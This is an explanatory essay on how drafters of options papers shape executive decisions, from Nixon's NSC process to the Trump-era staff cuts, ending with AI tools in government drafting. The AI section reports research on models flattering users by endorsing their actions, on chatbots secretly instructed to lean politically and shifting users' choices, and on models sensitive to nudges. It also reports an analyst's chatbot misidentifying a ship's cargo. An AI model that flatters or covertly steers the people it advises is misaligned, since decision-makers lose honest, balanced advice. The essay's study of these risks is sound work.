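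Biden and his aides told the Times that he had not approved every name in the large groups of prisoners whose sentences he reduced. They said he had discussed possible criteria and chosen which to use, and officials then worked out who met them. How far he controlled the result depends on how his staff described the criteria and how much discretion they had in applying them, and a handwritten signature would not have shown either.

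## Have executives found ways to get a fairer paper?

Executives who distrust their options papers have usually changed who writes the options, who checks them and who may object. In January 1969, Richard Nixon set up one of the most thorough systems for getting fairer papers, which included a rule against straw-man options.

### Nixon's rules

Henry Kissinger sent Nixon the plan on December 27, 1968, in a memo that the State Department later printed in *Organization and Management of U.S. Foreign Policy, 1969–1972*. Roger Morris of the National Security Council (NSC) staff credited Morton Halperin with drafting it. Halperin went on to write the bureaucrats' commandments with Leslie Gelb.

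Kissinger criticized how both Lyndon Johnson and Dwight Eisenhower had made decisions. Johnson had made most of his at a Tuesday lunch without a formal agenda or systematic follow-up, so departments were often unsure what he had decided. Eisenhower had used fully staffed papers, but his formal meetings took too much of his advisers' time. Kissinger wanted Nixon to have "all the realistic alternatives", the advantages and drawbacks of each, and the views of every interested agency.

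Under the plan, a paper went through five steps:

1. The White House issued a National Security Study Memorandum (NSSM), which ordered a study of a particular question.
2. A group of officials from several departments, usually under an assistant secretary of state, wrote a paper setting out the alternatives, their costs and their consequences.
3. A Review Group of more senior officials, with Kissinger in the chair, checked that the question deserved the council's time, that no relevant alternative was missing and that the facts were right.
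4. Kissinger's staff condensed the paper for a meeting of the council.
5. Nixon decided, and a National Security Decision Memorandum told the departments what he wanted and why.

Nixon's Review Group was supposed to frame the issues, not to reach "a compromise or consensus which hides alternatives". That rule would have forbidden removing the Joint Chiefs' view from Johnson's Vietnam paper, as someone did in November 1964. Nixon crossed out the CIA director's seat in the group on the approval form and wrote "no" beside it, but CIA officials attended its meetings in practice.

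The system seems to have worked well on biological weapons, which Nixon renounced in November 1969. According to the political scientist I. M. Destler, quoted in George (1972), *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the question had not reached the president before because neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending a change, even though only the Army really wanted the weapons. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, officials who like the status quo do best by proposing nothing. A study memorandum prevents this because the president can use it to raise a question that no department wants to raise.

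### How control passed to Kissinger's office

Kissinger told Nixon that the departments would normally write the papers and that his staff would only sharpen and combine the options. But he also proposed to set the council's agenda, chair the Review Group and have his staff prepare the papers for meetings. As chairman, he could send a paper back until he was satisfied with its options. He then added a cover memo with his own recommendation, which Nixon read. In it he could oppose a position that a department had successfully defended in the Review Group, and the departments usually had no chance to answer.

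Under the plan, Kissinger and Nixon could also use outside consultants and a planning staff to get early studies of controversial subjects "without arousing concern within the Departments".

Kissinger used his first study, on Vietnam, to get more honest information and to narrow the options. He sent identical questions to several departments, including questions outside their usual field. The CIA, for example, had to assess the South Vietnamese army, which had always been the military command's job. Landau's *Kissinger in the White House*, a hostile account in Harvard's student newspaper, reports that many estimates suddenly became more honest. The military command dropped its argument that American ground troops were wearing the enemy down. Competition from a second author had improved the information, much as the finance ministry's rival figure improved the proposals in the budget example.

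The study also included a separate list of options. Landau reported that Kissinger removed immediate withdrawal before the list reached the council. The most moderate choice left was Vietnamization, in which South Vietnamese forces would gradually take over the fighting. Landau relied largely on unnamed associates of Kissinger, but Daniel Ellsberg, who had drafted the options, later gave a similar account.

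The White House issued more than 80 study memoranda in Nixon's first year. A State Department official complained to Landau, "They had us tied up here for months and months", and wondered whether anyone had used the results. Landau thought Kissinger was deliberately keeping the departments busy, but a new administration that wanted to review every major policy would also have ordered many studies. Either way, officials who doubt that anyone will use their work have less reason to do it well, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

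Kissinger worried that others might control his choices in the same way. Pentagon officials who had met him about nuclear war plans recorded his "great concern" that they might "spring a completed package" on the council without his review, in a declassified note published by the National Security Archive. He also suggested that the president spend about two days studying the nuclear options and their consequences, so that he would understand them "in his bones". An executive who has studied a subject this closely depends much less on whoever drafts the next paper, but few subjects are important enough to get two days of a president's time.

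### Five options for southern Africa

In April 1969 Kissinger ordered a study of southern Africa, NSSM 39. White minorities ruled South Africa and Rhodesia, and Portugal still held Angola and Mozambique. A group led by the State Department wrote the paper, and the NSC discussed it in December. It contained five options:

| Option | Course of action |
|---|---|
| 1 | Closer ties with the white governments, to protect American economic and strategic interests |
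| 2 | Broader ties with both white and black governments, to encourage moderation |
| 3 | Limited ties with the white governments and public opposition to their racial policies, roughly the existing policy |
| 4 | A break with the white governments and closer ties with the black ones |
| 5 | Less involvement with both |

Option 2 was based on the premise that "the whites are here to stay" and that change could come only through them. The United States would keep criticizing racial repression in public but ease the isolation of the white governments and give black-ruled states more aid. Opponents in the State Department called this the "tar baby" option because they expected the United States to get stuck to the white governments. After the council met, Kissinger recommended a partial relaxation along the lines of Option 2, and Nixon approved it in January 1970.

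The paper largely did what the 1968 memo had promised. Its options had different aims, whereas McChrystal's differed only in the number of troops. Existing policy was the middle option, the one Nixon would have chosen according to Kissinger's joke, but Nixon chose Option 2, which was next to it. Option 1 may have influenced him by making Option 2 look moderate, an effect that extreme proposals had in the survey experiments. But Nixon was already sympathetic to closer relations with the white governments, so he might have chosen the same policy from a very different list.

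The forecast behind Option 2 turned out to be wrong. In April 1974 army officers overthrew the government in Lisbon, and by the end of 1975 Angola and Mozambique were independent. The Review Group could not check a prediction about who would rule southern Africa in ten years, though it could check whether a paper described the present accurately. Officials who doubted the prediction could argue against it in the Review Group, but not in the cover memo.

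### Teams that want their option to win

In 1953 Eisenhower tried a different method for choosing a strategy toward the Soviet Union. His staff set up three teams of officers, diplomats and other experts at the National War College and told each to make the best possible case for one course. They named the exercise Project Solarium, after the White House room where Eisenhower and his advisers had discussed the idea. George Kennan's team argued for containing Soviet power without a serious risk of general war. Major General James McCormack's team proposed drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and threatening war if the Soviets crossed it. Vice Admiral Richard Conolly's team argued for pushing Soviet power back.

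The teams worked for about five weeks and presented their cases to Eisenhower and the NSC on July 16. Each option in Solarium came from people whose job was to make it succeed, which made a straw man much less likely than in NSC-68, where Paul Nitze had written all four courses of action himself, including the three he rejected. In October Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2, a strategy that mostly followed Kennan's containment but relied heavily on nuclear weapons.

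However, the teams did not choose which courses to defend. The planners had considered a fourth course, in which the United States would give the Soviets about two years to accept its terms or face war, but dropped it before the teams began. Some historians also think Eisenhower already favored containment and used the exercise to win over Republicans who had campaigned for a more aggressive policy. The exercise also occupied about 20 senior people for more than a month, which is too much staff time for most decisions.

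Alexander George proposed a way to make this kind of argument routine. Under multiple advocacy, advisers from different parts of the government would debate in front of the president, and a neutral manager, usually the national security adviser, would keep the debate balanced. George set three conditions:

- No advocate should have a large advantage in influence, information, analytical help or skill in argument.
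- The president or someone acting for him should take part and oversee the debate.
- There should be enough time for a real exchange.

The manager would strengthen a side that was losing for lack of staff or status, and would find someone to defend an option that had no sponsor. This differs from appointing a devil's advocate, who argues a case without necessarily believing it. George cites James Thomson, who described how Johnson's circle "domesticated" its devil's advocates on Vietnam. In November 1964, nobody had finished the devil's advocate exercise.

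George had some evidence, mostly indirect, that this kind of discussion helps. Two of his students compared John F. Kennedy's handling of his two Cuban crises with nine rules for leading a group discussion, such as protecting minority opinions and asking for a second solution. Kennedy broke most of the rules before the Bay of Pigs and followed them in the missile crisis. But the students knew how both crises had ended, which may have affected how they judged the discussions.

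George also discussed a 1965 experiment by Joseph Bower, who simulated 58 budget committees, each with three Harvard business students. Members had identical goals in only some of the committees. Bower recognized that severe conflict could keep a group from agreeing on anything. George replied that Bower's committees had to decide unanimously or by majority vote, whereas a president can listen to a quarrel and then decide alone.

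Vigorous debate does not make up for missing facts. In 1954 American officials argued over whether to intervene in Indochina to save French forces besieged at Dien Bien Phu. George considered this an unusually effective example of multiple advocacy, but concluded that none of the participants had adequate analysis to support their claims.

Destler replied in the same journal issue that multiple advocacy had "limits and costs". The first condition is especially hard to meet, because much of an adviser's influence comes from the president's trust, and no manager can distribute that trust evenly. A president who dislikes open argument, as Nixon did, will also find a way to avoid it. Officials who lose in front of their colleagues may be slow to carry out the decision.

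Gerald Ford came closest to putting George's idea into practice. In September 1974 he created the Economic Policy Board. Treasury Secretary William Simon chaired it, and William Seidman, a White House assistant with no department to defend, ran its daily work. Roger Porter, who worked for the board, described it in *Presidential Decision Making* (1980). Its executive committee met most mornings, and its papers for Ford set out the options and each department's position. Because the members met so often, a drafter who misreported a department's view would soon hear about it. In one of Porter's cases, a 1976 decision on shoe imports, Ford chose aid for workers and companies over tariffs or quotas.

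Porter thought the board had served Ford well, but he had helped to run it. The board took up a lot of cabinet members' time, and it depended on Seidman's restraint and Ford's willingness to hear disagreement. Jimmy Carter replaced it when he took office.

### Can an adviser stay neutral?

Multiple advocacy depends on an adviser, often called an honest broker, who reports other people's views fairly. The usual example is Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to George H. W. Bush. Kelly Adams-Smith, who helped manage the flow of National Security Council papers under Barack Obama, describes an adviser who has the president's trust, avoids publicity and coordinates the departments' recommendations without bias. This adviser's committees develop several options instead of a single view.

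Adams-Smith credits this model with producing the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. But Scowcroft was not neutral on that question. In *A World Transformed* (1998), he and Bush describe the first NSC meeting after Iraq invaded in August 1990. Scowcroft was dismayed that some colleagues seemed ready to accept the invasion, and he arranged with Bush to open the next meeting with the case for reversing it. Bush may well have welcomed the advice, but Scowcroft was backing one option while he was responsible for keeping the process fair.

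The national security adviser would find it hard to stay out of the debate entirely. He sees the president more than almost anyone else and has read all the papers, so the president naturally asks what he thinks. *Process Makes Perfect* (Schake and Wechsler, 2017) reports that Kissinger conceded the honest broker role was better in theory but observed that most advisers join the debate anyway.

Some presidents do not want a broker. Ivo Daalder, Obama's ambassador to NATO, told Schake and Wechsler that the Scowcroft model requires a great deal of trust within an administration, which Obama didn't have. After interviewing officials from both parties, Schake and Wechsler concluded that presidents get around any process that doesn't suit them. Stephen Hadley, who advised George W. Bush, said, "Presidents get the national security process they deserve." This supports Krasner's view that presidents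 are responsible, though they often learn too late what their process leaves out. Schake and Wechsler note that the most common complaint in presidents' memoirs is that they had too few choices.

### Putting objections in writing

A simpler safeguard is to attach dissents to the paper so that nobody can edit them out during clearance. American intelligence agencies do this in their joint estimates. In the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau called the claim that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Bush nevertheless made the claim in his State of the Union address three months later. The following July, a White House official told reporters that neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, had read all of the roughly 90-page document, which had the dissent in an annex near the end.

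In Britain, a permanent secretary who thinks a plan is improper, unworkable or poor value for money can refuse to spend on it until the minister gives a written order, so the minister cannot overlook the objection. In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the top official at the Cabinet Office, objected to giving a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a children's charity in financial trouble. Two ministers ordered him to pay, and the charity closed that August. The ministers could not say that officials had hidden the risk from them. But such an objection comes late and concerns only the plan in front of the minister, so it does not add a better option.

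### Counting the options

Rules that require several options are common, and auditors have checked whether officials follow them. In 1998 the US General Accounting Office reviewed 20 economic analyses of federal regulations and found that five discussed no alternative to the proposed rule. The UK's National Audit Office, in *Option appraisal* (2011), found that departments' appraisals varied in quality and had too little influence on decisions.

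Auditors can detect a missing option more easily than a sham one. A sham option can have its own heading, cost estimate and row in the table, and it takes expert judgment to tell that nobody could have chosen it. Auditors could at least compare how much work went into each option. In the savings-account memo, for example, Bill Clinton's advisers listed far more arguments about the option they favored than about the more expensive plan. An imbalance like this doesn't prove that anyone was steering Clinton, but it would give an auditor reason to examine the memo more closely.

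American environmental law goes further. Federal agencies must consider reasonable alternatives before they approve major projects, and judges have overturned approvals because an agency ignored one. Agencies responded partly by writing documents hundreds of pages long, which few executives will read. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies more leeway in deciding which alternatives to study.

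### The White House since 2025

Donald Trump put strong formal safeguards in place on the first day of his second term. *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees*, which he signed on January 20, 2025, requires the NSC staff to consider "a full range of views and options" and present them fairly. The staff must also develop more options if the departments' options are inadequate. If members of the cabinet-level committee disagree, any voting member can formally refuse to concur and send the question to the full council, which the president chairs. Under that rule, officials could not easily have presented Johnson with a united front in 1964. But the national security adviser still sets the agenda and decides who attends, much as Kissinger did.

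Two days after Trump signed the memorandum, the White House sent home 160 of the staff who were supposed to do this work, according to Campbell (2026), in *The “Anti-Strategic President” Needs to Revive a Policy Process to Resolve Iran*. In May 2025 Trump removed Mike Waltz as national security adviser and gave the job to Marco Rubio, who remained secretary of state. On May 23 the White House dismissed dozens more staff, giving them 30 minutes to leave, according to Bowman and Ordoñez (2025), in *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup*. The Middle East section went from ten people to five.

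Estimates of the total cut vary. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports a plan to halve a staff of 350. Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026), which summarizes a CNN investigation, describes a fall from about 200 to less than half that. The figures may differ partly because some totals include the Situation Room and administrative staff.

The White House wanted to change how papers reached the president as well as reduce staff. Senior officials told Axios that the "bottom-to-the-top approach", in which working-level committees send options up through the deputies to the cabinet, was "going away". They cited Trump's decision to lift sanctions on Syria as an example of the new method. Trump announced the decision, and the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury told their deputies to carry it out. One official called this a "complete reverse workflow".

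Officials defended the change by saying that other presidents had needed the committees because their departments fought each other, whereas Trump's cabinet members got along and knew they were there to carry out his wishes. The change might save time, but it removes a safeguard. Obama learned about the smaller Afghan option because Joe Biden disagreed with the generals and helped to develop it. Cabinet members who see their job as carrying out the president's wishes have less reason to bring him an alternative.

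Rubio's two jobs also conflict, because the secretary of state argues for one department while the national security adviser is supposed to report every department's view fairly. Before him, only Kissinger had held both posts at once. Adams-Smith argues that the arrangement also deprives the president of a separate expert voice on foreign policy.

The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began in February 2026, severely tested the new system. Trump relied on a small circle that included Rubio and the envoy Steve Witkoff. According to Ynet, military planners had no part in the prewar discussions and then suddenly had to move forces to the Middle East. Former officials said a larger staff could have examined more closely whether Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, which it did. They also described a "fear of bringing bad news to the president". A former NSC official writing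 for Defense One (2026) saw no sign of the usual review by the committee of deputies.

In August a staff member who had recently left told Campbell that no working-level process on Iran was feeding the senior committees, and that only four or five people were advising Trump on it. Campbell blames this for Trump's announcement in July that the United States would charge a 20 percent fee on all shipping through the strait. The next day the White House revised the plan and offered safe passage to ships from Gulf states that invested in the United States. Trade, defense and State Department officials could have pointed out the problems beforehand, though Campbell concedes that no staff can stop a president from making bold announcements.

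Most of these accounts come from critics and former officials, some of whom lost their jobs in the cuts. Two of them acknowledged that a smaller council can act faster in a crisis. After the ceasefire between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a White House official told NOTUS that experts routinely briefed Trump, who had chaired several NSC meetings. The critics could still be right, because a president can be briefed often even when no one has worked out the alternatives.

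The council may be recovering some of its influence, though under Rubio's tighter control. *White House to replace National Security Council’s Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (Slattery, Pamuk and Landay, 2026) reported that his allies were moving into senior posts there by June 2026. *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor* (Martinez, 2026) reported that Trump made Rubio's appointment as national security adviser permanent in September.

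A president who cuts the staff still depends on what other people tell him. The few advisers in the room now decide which options and facts he hears, often with no paper that anyone else can check. While Trump was threatening to resume heavy strikes on Iran, an unnamed official quoted by Campbell warned that the military lacked the munitions to sustain operations safely, and added, "I don't think the White House is aware of that."

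## What carries over when an AI drafts the decision paper?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of a drafter's work. They summarize files, suggest options, write first drafts and comment on drafts by other people. Governments have published far more about which tools their staff may use than about how those tools have affected particular decisions.

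### What AI does in government papers now

The British government named one of its first AI tools for civil servants Redbox, after ministers' red boxes. According to *DSIT - Redbox*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official record of the tool, about 2,000 people were using it by February 2025, including staff in the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office. They used it mostly to summarize and redraft documents. The team that built Redbox retired its code in December 2025.

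By then the trade department had developed its own version, now called DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes the tool's Submissions Checker, which comments on a paper before it goes to a minister. One policy adviser called it "an independent pair of eyes" and said it saved time because fewer papers came back for correction.

British officials may also ask an AI for the first draft. In Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026), Ian Murray, a technology minister, answers a question about official guidance on prompting AI to draft submissions. Officials must read the draft, make sure it is accurate and relevant, and check its sources. The Cabinet Office told Parliament in May 2026 that officials working on legislation most often use AI to check and criticize drafts, and that a human lead drafter remains responsible for the text.

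It is hard to find out how often officials do any of this. Thomas (November 2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that Britain's Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify what an AI has written. New Zealand's Ministry of Defence has stricter rules, which require staff to get a deputy secretary's approval before they use AI-generated information in their work.

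Irish cybersecurity guidance from 2023 advised officials not to use generative AI to answer parliamentary questions or help draft government policy, according to the finance minister in Dáil Éireann's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Newer guidelines allow staff to use it to draft documents and summarize reports, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *State use of AI to retain human oversight* (2025). But departments still forbid AI-generated answers to legislators and the media, Hosford reports in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (2026). This protects the documents that outsiders read, but an options memo can steer a minister without any outsider seeing it.

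Australia's Attorney-General's Department lists "outlining options, risks or considerations" among its uses of AI, in a statement reproduced by ANU Cybernetics. The Australian Department of Finance planned to give up to 20,000 officials a shared chatbot from July 2026. Finance's own staff choose their AI tools by how secret the data is, not by the task, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. This rule can prevent leaks, but it allows the same tools for tidying a paragraph and for choosing which options to give a minister if the information is equally sensitive.

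US President Donald Trump himself reportedly spent hours consulting Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, during a meeting with Musk in December 2025. According to AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), Trump asked how Venezuelans might react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok's answer was that many would welcome his downfall. American forces seized Maduro a few weeks later.

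AFP notes that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump may already have wanted it, since he asked about the reaction to a capture, not whether to attempt one. But on this account, no department checked the forecast he got about a military operation, and the chatbot's owner was in the room when he got it.

A chatbot's error also nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report, circulated in the military, that claimed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Forces prepared to intercept it but called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US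 to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). The story rests on four anonymous sources. If they are right, the analyst trusted the chatbot's mistake and other people caught it.

### Comparing the two drafters

Human and AI drafters differ on the points that mattered most in the earlier cases:

| | Human drafter | AI drafter | Evidence about the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting options | The drafter lists them and can leave some out | The model suggests them, and an official decides which to keep | Mostly argument |
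| Writing the summary | The drafter chooses what to mention | The software may also fail to find a passage | Some testing of real tools |
| Leanings | A department, a career, personal beliefs | Effects of training, the owner's instructions, a tendency to agree with the user | Tests on invented problems |
| Objections | Rival offices comment during clearance | Rival offices may use the same model | Tests of shared errors, but not of clearance |
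| Record | Drafts, emails and memories | Anything from complete logs to nothing | Official rules and tool records |

An official can get ten options from a model in seconds, so lack of time is no longer a good excuse for offering only one. But he still decides which ones go to the minister. If he forwards only three, she won't learn about the other seven from him, just as she wouldn't if he had thought of all ten himself. In *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, published in early 2025, the Institute for Government expected that choosing from long lists of AI-generated options would become part of a policy official's job. It also warned that models tend to give standard answers unless the user pushes for something more radical.

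AI also makes straw-man options harder to detect. A model can give a straw-man option as many pages, figures and arguments as the favored one with almost no extra effort, so auditors would learn less from comparing the work behind each option.

The institute worried most that a model writing a first draft might put one political principle ahead of another without the official noticing. The minister would then get a recommendation based on priorities she doesn't share. A human drafter can do this too, but his superiors can ask him why he preferred one option. An official who accepted the model's draft without thinking it through may have no answer.

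### How a warning can disappear from a summary

The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT: Redbox* explains how the trade department's tool answered questions about long documents. It split each document into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector. Passages with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The tool converted the official's question in the same way and compared the directions using cosine similarity:

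similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the two vectors. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. After testing, the developers set a threshold of 0.65 to keep out irrelevant material.

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the risk. Suppose an official asks how much a welfare scheme will save, and the question's vector is (1, 0). A lawyer's warning that the scheme is illegal uses quite different words, and its vector is (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have a length of 1, so their similarity is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. That score is below the threshold, so the model writes its answer without the warning. Nobody has decided to hide anything, and every sentence in the answer may be true. The official could still find the warning by asking about the law or reading the file.

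The central version of Redbox could also lose a warning when it converted documents to plain text. According to the science department's record, this conversion could remove headings, tables and footnotes. An office that had lost an argument may have recorded its dissent in a footnote.

Britain's Home Office already uses an AI tool to summarise asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide individual claims. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked (22 percent) had failed. The department has not published its marking form, so outsiders can't tell how serious the failures were. Applicants can correct the interview record but never see the summary.

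Although asylum decisions differ from cabinet decisions, the summary does the same job as a cover memo. If officials summarize other summaries, as David Davis complained they did on paper, the losses accumulate. If each summary has a 90 percent chance of keeping a particular warning, independently of the others, the warning has about a 73 percent chance of surviving three summaries (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

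### Leanings without a career

An AI has no department to defend or promotion to lose, so it can write the case against a minister's favorite project without fearing her reaction. That would have been useful in the Robodebt case, where few subordinates would bring bad news to Malisa Golightly. An AI could also have written the case for leaving Vietnam that George Ball was too busy to finish in November 1964.

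But someone has to want the dissent and argue for it, as Joe Biden did with the smaller Afghan option. A dissent that an AI drafts on request stays in the file if the official who asked for it decides not to send it.

Models also have biases. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios written by experts. Some models recommended escalation significantly more often than others. All seven varied their recommendations by country, often recommending less forceful action for Russia and China than for the United States and Britain. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the results suggest that a government's choice of supplier could affect the advice its ministers receive.

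A model's owner can also change its leanings. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) reminded Trump in a letter that Musk had altered Grok to stop it from giving "politically correct" answers, and that Grok praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025. They are Trump's political opponents, but their concern about the owner's influence is fair. A minister can often guess what her finance ministry wants and correct for it, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, but she may not know what instructions a company has given its AI model or whether those instructions have recently changed.

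An AI may also tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Users also trusted the flattering answers more. The questions were mostly about personal conduct, so the effect may not be as large in policy advice. If it carries over, an official whose prompt reveals which option he favors is more likely to get a draft that supports it.

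An auditor can at least test an AI for this without waiting for a change of government, by giving it the same file twice and changing only the description of the minister who will read the draft. If the recommendation changes with the minister's party, the model is adapting to its reader. The auditor would need many runs, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Illingworth did something similar by rebuilding the Home Office's unpublished prompt and running it 100 times. The test covers only the model's draft, which an official could still rewrite to suit the minister.

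### Objections and records

Clearance works because other offices know and want different things. If they all use the same model, their comments may become more alike even though their interests still differ. The trade department's Redbox generated all its answers with one model, Claude 3 Sonnet, while the central version let staff choose among models from three companies.

Switching to another company's model may help less than it appears to. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. These results come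 from test questions with known answers, so it is still an assumption that models would also overlook the same policy options.

An AI checker also depends on what it can read. The Robodebt redraft stated clearly that no legislation was needed, and this fit the rest of the paper. A tool that checked only the final text would probably not have flagged it. If it had also checked the Social Services emails, it might have detected within seconds the contradiction that the busy officials missed.

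Officials may also become worse at checking drafts. The Institute for Government pointed out that policy officials have traditionally built their expertise by gathering and summarizing evidence, the tasks they are now handing to AI. If neither the minister nor her official has studied the question, real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, passes to the software and the people who configured it, even though the paper still carries the minister's signature and the official's name.

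AI could leave a much better record of how the options narrowed. The trade department stored a copy of every exchange with its Redbox, so an investigator with permission could see which options the model had suggested and the official had dropped. A record like that would have spared historians of November 1964 much guesswork. But the central Redbox kept data for only 30 days, and even administrators could not read it. The UK information regulator's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* confirms that freedom of information law covers text that public officials generate with AI for their work, but the law applies only to information the authority still holds.

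American agencies also have some discretion over what to keep. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, explained that using an AI does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt or answer probably becomes one if staff save it in an agency system and circulate it or use it for official business. Uncirculated rough notes and preliminary drafts may not count. An official who asks an AI for six options and immediately deletes three could therefore leave no trace of the deleted ones. Christina Romer's $1.8 trillion figure became public because someone had kept an earlier draft.

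White House records come under a different law. The House Democrats argued that every official prompt from Trump or his staff, and every answer, belongs to the United States and must be preserved. They asked for a private briefing by November 11. According to AFP, a White House official told Politico that the administration keeps all the records the law requires, but did not say whether that includes Trump's conversations with Grok.

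### Does AI-written advice change decisions?

Several experiments show that AI can influence people's decisions, though most of the participants were members of the public. The experiment closest to an executive's choice is in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, by Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025). About 300 American Democrats and Republicans took part. In one task they played a mayor with spare money to divide among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final decision. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to lean left or right.

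Participants moved their budgets toward the chatbot's politics, even when their own politics were the opposite. The Danish councilors, by contrast, often misread evidence that clashed with their views. A conversation may persuade people better than a table, or the participants may have cared less about an imaginary city's budget. People who knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, but the relationship was weak.

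AI can also influence the official who writes the paper. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social and political issues. Some used an AI assistant that suggested how to complete their sentences and consistently favored one side. Their opinions moved toward that side, and most did not notice the bias. Reading similar suggestions in a fixed list shifted opinions less. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not remove the shift.

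This matters for the British rule that officials must read through an AI's draft. An official who does so may catch an invented source or a wrong number. But the rule relies on an independent check, and the check is less independent if the draft has already changed what the official thinks.

*LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues* (Hui Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans, in which AI-written messages on subjects such as a carbon tax worked about as well as messages by ordinary people. Both moved opinions by only a few points on a 100-point scale. Drafters who use AI may gain more from its speed than from the quality of its arguments.

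The best test on officials is older and used a simpler kind of AI. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. But they may have been unusually cautious after a recent national scandal, in which authorities used an algorithm that discriminated against parents claiming childcare benefits. The result also may not carry over to AI-drafted papers, because a bare prediction is easier to question than several pages of fluent argument.

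None of these experiments gave an options memo to a minister or anyone like one. Researchers have shown that biased AI advice can shift people's choices, but not that an AI steers an experienced executive by leaving out an option or putting the one it favors in the middle. They could test this by giving officials the same problem with AI-written lists of options that differ by one option.

### When an AI reads the memo

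An AI can also read the paper. Redbox could summarize the recommendations in a submission, and the Institute for Government expected ministers to put questions to such tools directly. A minister may therefore get her first impression of a paper from a model's summary, or ask the model which option to choose.

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had models choose among options whose values were hidden in a table. The models could spend points to reveal a value before choosing. Sometimes the researchers nudged them by presenting one option as the default, suggesting one or highlighting some of the information. These nudges affected the models much more than they had affected people who did the same task earlier. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their choices but did not remove this heightened sensitivity.

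In an options memo, the default is usually the recommendation or the status quo. If models react to real memos as they did to this game, a drafter who labels his favored option "recommended" will influence a minister's AI more than he would influence the minister. The game left out politics, history and other departments, so the size of the effect in government is unknown.

The wording of the question matters too. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with samples of several hundred people on moral dilemmas. The models favored inaction more strongly than people did. Most also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. The researchers traced both tendencies to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

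Suppose a minister's AI answers "yes" 30 percent of the time when asked, "Should the minister approve the scheme?" and 40 percent of the time when asked, "Should the minister reject the scheme?" Support for the scheme is 30 percent with the first wording and 60 percent with the second, where a "no" counts as support. A drafter who knew this could raise support by 30 percentage points by rewording one line of the paper, without changing the facts or options.

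A minister's office can put both wordings of a question to an AI in separate sessions and compare the answers. If they differ, the office knows that the wording is affecting the advice, though it still has to work out which answer to believe. This test is harder to run on a person, who would tire of answering every question twice and would remember the first answer.
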